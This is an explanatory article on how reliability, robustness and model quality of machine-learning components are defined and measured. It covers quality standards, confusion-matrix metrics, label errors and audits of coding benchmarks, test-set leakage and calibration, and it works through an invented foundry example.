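# Reliability of machine-learning components: how robustness and model quality are measured, and what the measurements guarantee

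## What a machine-learning component is and which qualities it should have

A machine-learning component is a piece of software whose central function is learned from data rather than written out as rules by a programmer. Such components flag suspicious card payments, read the addresses on parcels and pick out flawed parts on production lines. Other software acts on their outputs, so its developers need to know how often the outputs will be wrong, under which conditions, and what will happen when something breaks. Engineers have asked these questions about relays, pumps and ordinary programs for decades, and their terms (reliability, robustness, probability of failure) suit machine learning well enough. Measuring these properties is harder, and much of the difficulty comes from the nature of the component.

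### The component and the system around it

In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) divide a machine-learning (ML) component into up to three parts: a data pipeline that turns raw production data into inputs for the model, the trained model itself, and, where other software needs it, a post-processing step that puts the output into the right format. Most of the authors work at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The ML component is part of what they call an ML-enabled system, which also includes the software that supplies the data, the software that uses the output, and a monitoring component that raises an alert when a measured value crosses a preset limit.

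In a hypothetical foundry with invented numbers, a camera photographs each casting on a conveyor. The data pipeline crops the picture and evens out the brightness, the model turns the picture into a score for how likely the casting is to be defective, and the post-processing step compares the score with a threshold and sends the line controller either "release" or "hold". A gate then lets the casting through or pushes it onto a bench, where an inspector looks at it. One casting in 100 is defective. The classifier holds 95% of the defective castings and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 castings, then, 100 are defective, and the classifier holds 95 of them and releases 5. It also sends 495 of the 9,900 sound castings to the bench unnecessarily.

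It helps to distinguish strictly between the model, the component and the whole system, because one can get worse or fail while another does not. Suppose a software update makes the pipeline crop each picture ten pixels tighter and cuts off the rim, where cracks tend to form. The component is now worse, although the model file is unchanged. If the classifier correctly sends "hold" but the gate jams and a cracked casting leaves the plant, the system has failed but the component has not. If the classifier releases a cracked casting, the component has failed, even if a pressure test further down the line stops the casting before it reaches the customer.

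### No specification to test against

The same foundry might run an ordinary program that reads a gauge and holds any casting whose bore is more than 0.1 mm off 40 mm. A tester can check that the program releases a casting at 40.09 mm and holds one at 40.11 mm. If it releases one at 40.2 mm, it has a bug, and someone can find and fix the faulty line.

*Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems* (Santhanam, 2020) explains that this procedure assumes the team has written down, or at least understands, at design time which outputs belong to which inputs. A bug is then any behaviour that differs from what the team expected. A learned function has no such specification. Nobody at the foundry can write down what a crack looks like in pixels, which is why the foundry wanted a classifier. Instead, it has labelled photographs, and training searches for a function that approximates the mapping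 from photograph to label. The photographs are a poor substitute for a specification because they cover a finite number of castings and their labels are inspectors' judgements, which are sometimes wrong.

The other difficulty is that some wrong outputs are expected. Santhanam's example is an image classifier that occasionally labels a cat as a dog, which the statistics of the method allow for. He concludes that there is no simple way to define a defect in such software. The five cracked castings missed in every 10,000 are wrong outputs, but none of them alone is evidence that anyone made a mistake. This makes debugging harder. The cause may be the algorithm, its settings, bad labels, training data with too few examples of one kind of crack, a bug in the machine-learning library, or simply the error rate that the builders accepted. Retraining until the classifier catches one missed casting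 can also change its outputs on castings it used to get right. Since testers already know that the component will make some errors, they ask how often it errs, on which castings and with what consequences.

An ML component still has requirements, and many of them come from the production line. It must answer within 200 milliseconds, before the casting reaches the gate. It must send no more than 600 castings per 10,000 to the bench, because the inspector can't look at more. It must let through no more bad castings than the contract allows. Lewis and colleagues call these system-derived requirements, and they point out that the people who train the model often never see them, because a separate team or an outside contractor does the training. An engineer can test every one of these requirements. Everybody would also like to require the component to hold every defective casting and no sound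 one, but it is sure to break that requirement.

### Failure, reliability, robustness, resilience

These four words get mixed up constantly, in product literature above all.

A failure is an output or action that departs from what the component's users required of it. On the foundry line, each of the 500 wrong outputs in 10,000 is a failure. A dangerous failure is one that can cause harm. Only the five releases of defective castings are dangerous; the 495 needless holds take up an inspector's time. Failures are events, while the other three words name abilities, and no single event is enough to determine whether a component has them.

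Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated period or number of demands under stated conditions. A demand is one occasion on which the system asks the component for an output, here one casting. Because wrong outputs will occur eventually, it is natural to state reliability as a probability. If only dangerous failures count, the chance that any one casting leads to a failure is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. The chance that a shift of 1,000 castings passes without a dangerous failure is then (1 − 0.0005)^1000, or about 61%, if failures are independent of one another. Whether 61% is good enough depends on who buys the castings. A maker of garden benches may accept dangerous failures in half of all shifts, but the classifier is unreliable for a maker of brake parts who wants 99 shifts in 100 to be free of them.

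Robustness is the ability to keep performance up when inputs or conditions change in a specified way, and resilience is the ability to keep or regain an acceptable level of service after a disruption. A component can have any one of the three abilities and lack the others:

- On the bench maker's line the lamps are new and the moulds never change, and 61% of shifts are clean, which satisfies the customer. The classifier is reliable. When the lamps age, its catch rate drops from 95% to 70%, and when the camera cable breaks, the line stands still until the next morning.
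- On the brake maker's line the classifier catches 95% of defective castings under new lamps and 95% under lamps at half power. It is robust to dimming. It also falls well short of what the customer asked for, in bright light and dim light alike, and a broken cable stops this line too.
- On another line the classifier misses more than its customer can accept and gets worse as the lamps age. But when the main camera goes dead, the data pipeline switches to a cheap spare within a second, inspection goes on at a quarter of the speed, and full service is back in ten minutes. That is resilience, with a poor classifier behind it.

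Robustness always needs its "to what". The brake maker knows about dimming and knows nothing about oil on the lens.

The stated conditions in the definition of reliability deserve as much care as the number. Engineers call the range of conditions within which a reliability claim holds the operating envelope. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs the component receives in use. Suppose a new alloy raises the share of defective castings from 1% to 3%, and the classifier still catches 95% of them. The chance of a dangerous failure per casting triples to 0.0015, and the chance of a work shift without such a failure falls from 61% to about 22%. The component is unchanged, but its inputs now differ from those in the tests. This is an instance of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use.

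### Quality models, and what ISO/IEC 25059 adds

In software engineering, a quality model is a structured list of the properties that a good program should have, with each one defined so that buyers and builders can specify, measure and evaluate against it. The best known is ISO/IEC 25010, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. According to arc42's reference page *ISO/IEC 25059*, the current version of ISO/IEC 25010 has nine top-level characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Each divides into sub-characteristics, and Santhanam notes that the version he used had more than two dozen attributes. Accuracy, the figure that model builders usually report, comes under only one sub-characteristic, functional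 correctness.

ISO/IEC 25059 extends this model to AI systems. The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), builds on the 2011 version of 25010. According to its introduction, AI systems need a separate model because they can replace human decisions, work from noisy or incomplete data, give probabilistic outputs and adapt while in operation. The standard revises functional correctness and adds five sub-characteristics: user controllability, functional adaptability, robustness, transparency and intervenability, which is an operator's ability to step in soon enough to prevent harm. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published the same text as *Software engineering* (2024).

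ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2022), a draft of the first edition, keeps the old definition of functional correctness, which is the degree to which a system gives correct results with the needed precision. It adds a note that machine-learning methods do not usually achieve this in all observed circumstances, because "a certain error rate is expected in their outputs", and that evaluators therefore have to measure both correctness and incorrectness carefully. An engineer who follows the note has to report a rate instead of simply marking a component as correct. The draft also warns of trade-offs among correctness, robustness and efficiency, so improving one may worsen another.

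Functional adaptability is the degree to which a system can accurately take in information from data, or from the results of its own earlier actions, and use it in later predictions. It does not require continuous learning. A system that switches between two classification models when its surroundings change also qualifies. The standard notes that adaptability is not always good, because a system can reinforce its own doubtful earlier choices. The foundry could easily build such a system by retraining the classifier each night on the castings that the inspector had examined. Because the inspector sees only held castings, the training data would include the 495 false alarms but not the five defective castings that slipped through, and the classifier may well drift towards releasing more castings.

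The 2022 draft defines robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its level of performance "under any circumstances". These include unseen, biased and invalid inputs, adversarial inputs (built to cause errors), outside interference and harsh environments. The model classifies robustness as part of reliability, but its description of harsh environments includes "generalization, resilience, reliability", so reliability also appears as part of robustness. "Any circumstances" also gives testers little guidance, since some circumstances, such as a covered lens, make it impossible for any classifier to find cracks. Because robustness is defined as a degree, a system doesn't have to be perfect, but someone still has to decide which circumstances count. The measures are in a separate document, which ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, the project page for its successor, describes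 as guidance for quality evaluation.

A second edition of 25059 is in preparation. CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), the European listing of the draft, gives the main changes as alignment with the 2023 revision of 25010, a new quality model for AI services, and environmental sustainability as a further sub-characteristic. The draft's definition of robustness replaces "level of performance" with the more exact "level of functional correctness" but keeps "any circumstances". National bodies voted on the draft from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026. In June 2026 ISO listed it at stage 40.60, the close of that vote, and it had not yet replaced the 2023 edition. A September 2026 copy of the arc42 page mentions a final draft, a stage that does not appear in ISO's June list. The June list also has separate projects for assessing the reliability of AI systems, for assessing their resilience, and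 for statistical methods of assessing the robustness of neural networks. The first two were at an early stage, and the third had reached the close of its own vote.

### The Software Engineering Institute's model

Lewis and colleagues have a more practical complaint about 25059. It mixes properties of the whole system with properties of the component, and someone who has only the model cannot assess many of the system properties. Their example is co-existence, the ability of a product to share an environment with other products without harming them. If the foundry's classifier runs on the same computer as the conveyor controller, the two have to be run together to see whether they disturb each other. The system's engineers can translate co-existence in advance into limits on memory and on time per picture, which the model's builders can test without the rest of the system.

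To sort the component's properties from the system's, the team copied out 163 quality attributes word for word from three standards (25010, 25059 and 25019, which covers quality in use) and two studies, one from the travel company Booking.com and one by academic researchers. Each attribute went on a card. Putting cards with the same meaning together left 80 groups. Four people, two from software engineering and two from data science, then labelled every group according to where an attribute of that kind is testable. They found 44 groups that a tester can check on the component. They marked 65 as attributes of the system that place requirements on the component, and 40 of these were also among the 44. Ten groups made sense only for the whole system. (The published counts account for 79 of the 80 groups.)

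Before discussion, the four labellers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The team had expected this from people of different backgrounds, and resolved the differences through discussion. The initial disagreement suggests that even specialists have to use judgement to distinguish a component from a system. The team distilled the 44 groups into 35 definitions. It dropped trustworthiness because it mixed other attributes, added a fifth member for the final rounds, and ended with 30 attributes in seven categories.

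| Category | Quality attributes in the model of Lewis and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Behavior analysis | analyzability, monitorability, testability, understandability |
| Confidence | explainability, functional correctness, interpretability |
| Consistency | repeatability, reproducibility |
| Continued operation | deployability, resilience, reliability, resource utilization, robustness, time behavior |
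| Maintenance and evolution | domain adaptability, maintainability, modifiability, portability, replaceability, retrainability, reusability |
| Responsible AI | compliance, economic risk, fairness, health and safety risk, inclusivity, societal and ethical risk |
| Security and privacy | privacy, resistance (to malicious use) |

Here, reliability, robustness and resilience are three attributes of continued operation. A component is reliable if it can "perform specified functions without failure under normal operation". It is robust if it can "preserve its level of functional correctness under specified fault modes or conditions". It is resilient if it can provide and maintain "an acceptable level of service in the face of technical challenges". The word "specified" in the definition of robustness improves on ISO/IEC's "any circumstances", because somebody then has to list the faults and conditions,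 such as lamps at half power, a smeared lens or a dead column of pixels.

The other two definitions are looser. The definition of reliability includes no period of time or number of demands, whereas the one in 25010 includes a specified period. Without a period or a number of demands, nobody can calculate a figure like the 61% above. The definition of resilience covers maintaining a service but not restoring it, although plant managers often ask about recovery time first. The ISO/IEC model has no entry called resilience, but it covers much of the same ground with fault tolerance and recoverability, both listed under reliability. So if a supplier using the SEI model calls a component "reliable", a buyer using the ISO/IEC model may take that to include recovery from faults, which the supplier did not mean.

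The quality model also omits data quality from its 30 attributes, even though it defines the data pipeline as part of the component. Lewis and colleagues think data needs its own quality model and name this as their next step. Until it exists, a team could check every attribute in the table without ever checking whether its photographs are labelled correctly.

### What practitioners test

In August and September 2025 the same authors surveyed people they had invited from a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial organisation. Of the 22 who completed the survey, more than half either did not know quality attributes or had only read about them.

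An open survey question asked respondents which properties they usually test in ML models. The 128 answers fell under 44 headings, most with only one or two mentions. Accuracy and related measures made up about 19% of all answers, followed by inference quality, latency and bias at about 6% each. The paper takes this as confirmation that testing today concentrates on the quality of predictions. That is plausible, but the question's wording, "do you (or should you)", covered both what respondents test and what they think they should test, so actual practice could be even narrower.

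Respondents rated reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness as the five most important of the model's own 30 attributes. They considered resistance to malicious use the hardest to test, followed by resilience, and placed resource utilization and time behavior among the easiest. The foundry example suggests roughly the same pattern. Checking the 200 milliseconds only requires a timer, while testing resilience requires deliberately breaking the camera, the cable, the network and the power supply in turn, and deciding beforehand how much service is acceptable during each failure. Respondents also named scalability often enough to put it in the top ten, although it had been removed from the model as a property of the system.

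A survey of 22 people is weak evidence. Each respondent is 4.5% of the sample, so neighbouring items in the rankings could swap places if two or three people changed their answers. The respondents were invited from three kinds of organisation, and even in a random sample of 22 practitioners, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. The 128 answers don't enlarge the sample, because they come from the same 22 people, about six each. The difficulty ratings are opinions, as nobody timed the tests. All 22 agreed that considering quality attributes uncovers problems that would otherwise surface only in production, but the statement was worded in favour of the idea and came at the end of a survey about it. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge the small sample as a threat to their findings and plan a larger evaluation.

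## How accurately a component predicts

Accuracy is the share of a component's outputs that are right. The foundry's classifier, an example with invented numbers, has an accuracy of 95%. Whether that is good depends on which outputs are wrong, how common defects are, how many castings the testers examined and who labelled them.

### The confusion matrix

The classifier can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A confusion matrix counts all four:

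| | Held | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Four ratios come out of this table.

- Accuracy is the share of all castings that the classifier treats correctly: (95 + 9,405) / 10,000, or 95%.
- Recall is the share of defective castings that it holds: 95 / 100, or 95%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound castings that it holds: 495 / 9,900, or 5%.
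- Precision is the share of held castings that really are defective: 95 / 590, or about 16%.

Accuracy and recall are equal only because the example has the same error rate for both kinds of casting. The inspector at the bench notices the low precision, because five of every six castings that reach her are fine.

The word "precision" is ambiguous. People also use "prediction precision" to mean how good the predictions are in general, and ISO/IEC's definition of functional correctness uses "precision" to mean how fine-grained a result has to be. A supplier who advertises this classifier with "95% prediction precision", meaning accuracy, is correct in the sense he intends. But a plant manager who thinks the figure is the share of held castings that are defective will expect 5 needless holds among every 100 castings on the bench, when there will actually be 84.

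Each matrix also describes the classifier at only one threshold. If the foundry lowers the score at which the classifier holds a casting, recall and the false-alarm rate each rise or stay the same. A recall figure therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, since a classifier that holds every casting has a recall of 100%.

### The same classifier on a worse line

Write π for the share of castings that are defective, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. Out of all castings, the classifier correctly holds a share πr and needlessly holds a share (1 − π)f, so

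precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

With π at 1%, precision is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 16%. If a bad batch of metal raises the share of defective castings to 20%, then out of every 10,000 castings the classifier holds 1,900 of the 2,000 defective ones and 400 of the 8,000 sound ones, and precision rises to 1,900 / 2,300, or about 83%. Although the classifier has not changed, 100 of the 7,700 released castings are now defective (1.3%), compared with 5 of 9,410 before (0.05%). The bench also receives 2,300 castings per 10,000, when it can take only 600.

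Accuracy stays at 95% throughout, so it does not reflect these differences. On the normal line, a rule that releases every casting is 99% accurate, four percentage points better than the classifier, yet catches no defects. It scores higher because accuracy gives a needless hold the same weight as a missed defect. If a missed defect costs c times as much as a needless hold, the classifier's errors cost 5c + 495 per 10,000 castings, and those of the release-everything rule cost 100c. The classifier is therefore cheaper whenever c is above about 5.2. That is surely the case for brake parts, but for garden benches the cost ratio needs checking.

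Builders often collect test sets with equal numbers of defective and sound examples. On 500 of each, this classifier would flag 475 defective castings and 25 sound ones, for a precision of 95%. That figure does not apply to the production line, where the share of defects is different. Recall and the false-alarm rate do carry over if the defects on the line are of the same kinds as those in the test set, so an engineer can calculate precision on the line by putting these two rates into the formula with the real share of defects.

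### What a thousand castings can establish

Suppose the foundry tests the classifier on 1,000 castings from the line and it gets 950 right. Another 1,000 would have given a slightly different count. Wilson's method, a standard way to account for this variation, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 93.5% to 96.2% for the classifier's accuracy, which is narrow enough for most purposes. If the test were repeated many times, about 95 of every 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true accuracy.

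The same 1,000 castings contain only about ten defective ones, and recall is measured on those ten alone. If the classifier finds all ten, the result supports only a recall of at least about 74%, at one-sided 95% confidence, because a classifier with a true recall of 74% would still find all ten about one time in twenty (0.74^10 is about 0.05). If it finds nine, the bound drops to about 61%. To support a recall of at least 95%, the classifier would have to find 59 defects out of 59, which means collecting about 5,900 castings from the line. Reliability engineers use the same calculation to bound the failure probability of a system that has not yet failed in testing.

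A report should also state which accuracy an interval estimates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two kinds that evaluators tend to confuse. *New Report*, NIST's summary of its publication AI 800-3 on the statistics of AI evaluation, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider population of similar questions. If the foundry's classifier always gives the same output for the same picture, its accuracy on those 1,000 pictures is exactly 95%, with no uncertainty. The interval from 93.5% to 96.2% is for its accuracy on castings that nobody has photographed yet. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of test items, and NIST points out that two language models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly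 on the wider population of questions.

Suppose the foundry draws castings at random from its current production line, keeps them out of training, runs them through the whole component, including the pipeline, and scores the results against correct labels. It can then claim with 95% confidence that the component is right on 93.5% to 96.2% of demands from that operational profile. This is precise enough for the foundry to reject a bad supplier. However, labels are often wrong, and test items often end up in the training data.

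### Wrong labels

If 3% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong at random, a perfect classifier scores 97%. A classifier with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with the label when it is wrong and the label is right (0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0485), or when it is right and the label is wrong (0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285). Its apparent error rate is the sum, 7.7%. When both are wrong, they agree, and the prediction is counted as correct. If the label-error rate is ν and the apparent error rate is a, the true error rate is (a − ν) / (1 − 2ν).

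Label errors distort measured recall far more when defects are rare. If 100 of 10,000 castings are defective and 3% of the labels are wrong at random, 3 defective castings are labelled "sound" and 297 sound ones are labelled "defective". The test set then has 394 castings labelled defective, and three quarters of them are sound. A perfect classifier would flag only 97 of the 394, for a measured recall of 25%. The foundry's real classifier would score higher, at 27%, because some of its false alarms happen to fall on sound castings labelled defective.

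*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) gave the first broad count of wrong labels, across ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged items whose labels had a low probability under a trained model. Five paid workers then checked each flagged item, or each one in a sample for two very large sets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% for QuickDraw (sketches). The average was 3.3%, which is a lower bound because nobody checked the items the algorithm hadn't flagged.

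Estimates of the share of wrong labels can be far too low. For ImageNet, the standard test of image classifiers, Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000, or 5.8%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel the same images from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class and that 3.8% show none of the thousand classes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared these new annotations with an earlier relabelling by another team. Leaving out doubtful cases, the share of wrong labels was 11.1% according to one set and 15.7% according to the other, and the two agreed on whether a given label was right for only 86% of the images. The measured error rate therefore depends on who does the labelling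 and which rules they follow.

Harder tests written by experts have also contained errors. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. *HLE-Verified* (2026) sorts the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, into 668 that passed checking unchanged, 1,143 that needed revision and 689 that remain uncertain. Eight language models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision.

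Rankings are less affected than scores. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels left the order of models on ImageNet unchanged, and *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports largely stable rankings for object detectors even though their scores shifted. Stable rankings are some help to a team choosing between two classifiers, but an engineer who needs to know how many cracked castings will get out needs the absolute figure. Rankings can also be unreliable when the models learned in different ways. When Volkov and colleagues tested models with the new ImageNet labels, EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's own training labels, gained 0.05 points, while the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 gained 5.1, narrowing its gap to EVA-02 from about 19 points to 14. Some of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, since the new scheme accepts any object in the picture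 as a right answer. But EVA-02 was scored the same way, and it had presumably already learned the dataset's labelling habits, including its mistakes.

Systematic labelling errors are worse than random ones. If the foundry's inspectors regularly overlook hairline cracks near the rim, they will label those castings as sound in both the training and the test photographs. The classifier then learns to release castings with such cracks, and each release counts as correct in the test.

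Label noise can also lead developers to overlook a model's real errors. Once language models reach about 95% on a test, developers tend to blame the remaining errors on the labels and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this explanation by cleaning up subsets of fifteen such tests. On most of the tests, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from bad questions or labels. But on most of the cleaned tests, none of the leading models of January 2025 reached 100%, even where the tasks were elementary.

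### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The label on a programming task is usually a set of automatic tests, and those can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a real bug report and the code as it was at the time, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, and three engineers checked each candidate to remove unfair tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports how well those checks worked.

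At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One task required a function called exactly `get_annotation`, so a correct fix with any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra functions that nobody had asked for, and the remaining 7 had assorted faults.

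OpenAI's audit establishes that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are seriously flawed. Those 82 are 59.4% of the 138 tasks audited, but that rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because OpenAI did not draw the 138 at random. It picked tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts, and a model is likely to keep failing a task whose tests reject correct answers.

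This selection effect can be strong, as the foundry example shows. With 3% of labels wrong and a classifier that errs 5% of the time, classifier and label disagree on 770 castings in 10,000, and the label is wrong on 285 of those. A team that rechecks only the disagreements will therefore find that 37% of the labels it looks at are wrong. If the classifier's true error rate fell to 1%, that share would rise to 75%, even though the labels were no worse than before. Guo measured the effect on ImageNet with 66 classifiers. Among the images that all 66 got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, against 11.1% of all images. Someone collecting hard cases would want only 11% of the images that all 66 got wrong, the correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

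A second drawback of rechecking only the failures is that it misses wrong labels that raise a model's score. In the foundry's case, the classifier and the label are both wrong for 15 castings in 10,000, and rechecking disagreements can't find these errors. One remedy is to also recheck some apparent successes. *From Small to Large* (2026), an evaluation of language models on medical questions, did this when auditing its answer keys, adding 60 random questions that all twelve models had answered correctly, although the auditor was itself a language model.

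After its first audit, OpenAI told developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of that benchmark, which screened all 731 public tasks with an automatic filter and reviewed the 286 it flagged. Human engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while AI agents under human supervision found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all 731 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests that incomplete fixes could pass, an error in the model's favour. The best models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark, so they must have passed a fair number of the tasks that OpenAI counts as broken. Similar grading errors affect τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

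### Test data in the training set

Leakage is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in the training data, which lets a model score from memory. SWE-bench is exposed to leakage because its tasks come from public code. To check for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 try to elicit memorized details of each task from three other models from late 2025, over 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible to solve from the description alone. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the project's release notes, which mention the parameter that the hidden tests required. Leakage raises scores, and there is no reason to expect this to cancel out the effect of flawed tests, which lower them.

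Leakage can also occur in data a factory collects itself. Suppose the foundry's camera takes several frames of every casting, and an engineer shuffles all the frames and sets aside a fifth for testing. Most test frames will then show a casting that also appears in the training set. Even if only half do, and the classifier gets 99% of those right but only 91% of the others, its measured accuracy will be 95%, while its accuracy on new castings will be 91%.

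These proportions are realistic. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of data-centre hardware, groups near-identical images by comparing their 64-bit fingerprints and keeps each group on one side of the split. With a random split of the same images, 75% of the test images would have had a near copy in training. Leakage can also raise scores substantially. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) leaked 10% and then 20% of the data into a clean split of a driving dataset, and two common measures of detection quality rose by more than 12% at each step.

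*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) finds that scores drop after duplicates are removed because test images had leaked into training, not because the training set is smaller. The experiments used images made from malicious programs. Models correctly classified 94.1% to 100% of test images that had a near copy in the training set. When the experimenters removed every training image related to a test image and then padded the training set with other duplicates, accuracy did not climb back towards its earlier level.

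The solution is to split the data by whatever makes items alike, at least by casting and preferably by mould or production week. The model's developers also must not have access to the test set. If they try twenty versions of the model and keep the one with the best test score, they have fitted the model to the test set, even though they never trained it on those pictures. In July, NIST (2026) announced a testing programme with datasets that developers never get to see.

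### Results by subgroup

An average can hide a group of inputs on which the component does badly. Volkov and colleagues marked objects in ImageNet that appear only as toys, drawings or other stylised depictions. EffNetV2, a conventional image classifier, was right on 88.8% of all images with a single label and on 79.0% of the stylised ones. Only 410 of the 31,448 images are stylised, so the weakness lowers overall accuracy by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. Santhanam describes the general technique of data slicing, in which testers divide the data by conditions that matter to the business and look for slices where the model underperforms or where data is missing.

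Sampling error is a problem again when slices are small. With 410 images the uncertainty is about four points either way, so the gap of nearly ten points is real. In the same table, EffNetV2 does 2.5 points better than average on reflections in mirrors and water, but that slice has only 228 images, so the difference could easily be luck. A tester who cuts the data into fifty slices should expect a few to look bad by chance.

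For the foundry, the obvious slices are kinds of defect. Suppose that 80 of the 100 defective castings are porous and 20 are cracked, and that the classifier holds back 79 of the porous castings and 16 of the cracked ones. Its recall is still 95%, yet it releases one cracked casting in five. The test on 1,000 castings would hardly have shown this, since it would have included only about two cracked ones. If the brake maker wants evidence of 95% recall on cracks alone, the foundry needs to test at least 59 cracked castings with no misses. To find that many, it would have to photograph about 29,500 castings or search its scrap bin.

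## Whether the component's stated confidence can be trusted

A classifier usually outputs a number along with its label, and people tend to read that number as the chance that the label is right. If that reading were correct, the foundry could accept the classifier's label when the number is high and send the other castings to the inspector. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two similar cases. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about an obstacle, and a diagnosis network should pass a patient to a doctor when its confidence is low.

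Such hand-overs only work if the errors are concentrated among the low-confidence outputs. It also helps whoever chooses the cut-off if outputs with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A component can have either property without the other, so testers measure them separately.

### Calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score

A component is perfectly calibrated if, for every p, a share p of the outputs with confidence p are right:

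P(output is right | confidence = p) = p.

No finite test can check this for every p. Testers therefore group the outputs into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right outputs. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs n_b in each bin b out of N in total:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

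A component can have a small calibration error and still be wrong three times as often as its stated confidence implies. Suppose it makes 1,000 predictions, 800 with 99% confidence and 200 with 87%. If 776 of the 800 are right (97%) and 174 of the 200 are right (87%), the calibration error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.016. A user who trusts the 99% expects 8 errors among the 800 predictions, but there are 24. A two-point gap can have this effect when confidence is close to 100%, and people are least likely to check those predictions.

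Another component is also right on 950 of the 1,000 but attaches 95% confidence to every output. Its calibration error is zero, yet its confidence is useless, because the 50 wrong outputs look exactly like the right ones. What it lacks is discrimination, which testers usually measure with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half:

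AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong).

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The first component has 950 × 50 = 47,500 pairs of a right and a wrong output. The right output has the higher confidence in 776 × 26 = 20,176 of them, and 23,148 are ties, so AUROC is 0.67. For the component that always reports 95%, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

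The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)².

Lower scores are better. The measure is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and it tends to improve when the component is right more often.

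| Confidence attached to the 1,000 predictions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on 800, 87% on 200 | 0.016 | 0.0462 | 0.67 |
| 97% on 800, 87% on 200 | 0 | 0.0459 | 0.67 |
| 95% on all | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.50 |

The calibration error also depends on how confidence levels are grouped into bins. Suppose a component gives half its outputs 92% confidence and the other half 98%, and is right on 97% of the first group and 93% of the second. It is less accurate on the group where its confidence is higher. With a single bin from 90% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the calibration error is zero. With a separate bin for each group, the error is 0.05.

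A low calibration error is even easier to get when defects are rare. Of the 9,410 castings that the foundry's classifier releases, 9,405 are sound. If the classifier assigned 99.95% confidence to every release, it would be almost perfectly calibrated on releases, but those scores could not be used to distinguish the five defective castings from the sound ones.

### Repairing the numbers

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small image network from 1998, with a much more accurate 110-layer network. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but the larger network's was substantially higher. The researchers suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by raising the network's confidence.

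Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, this leaves accuracy unchanged. In a two-class component, it also preserves the order of the confidences, so AUROC stays the same. Poor calibration is therefore easy to repair, but poor discrimination requires a better model or better pictures.

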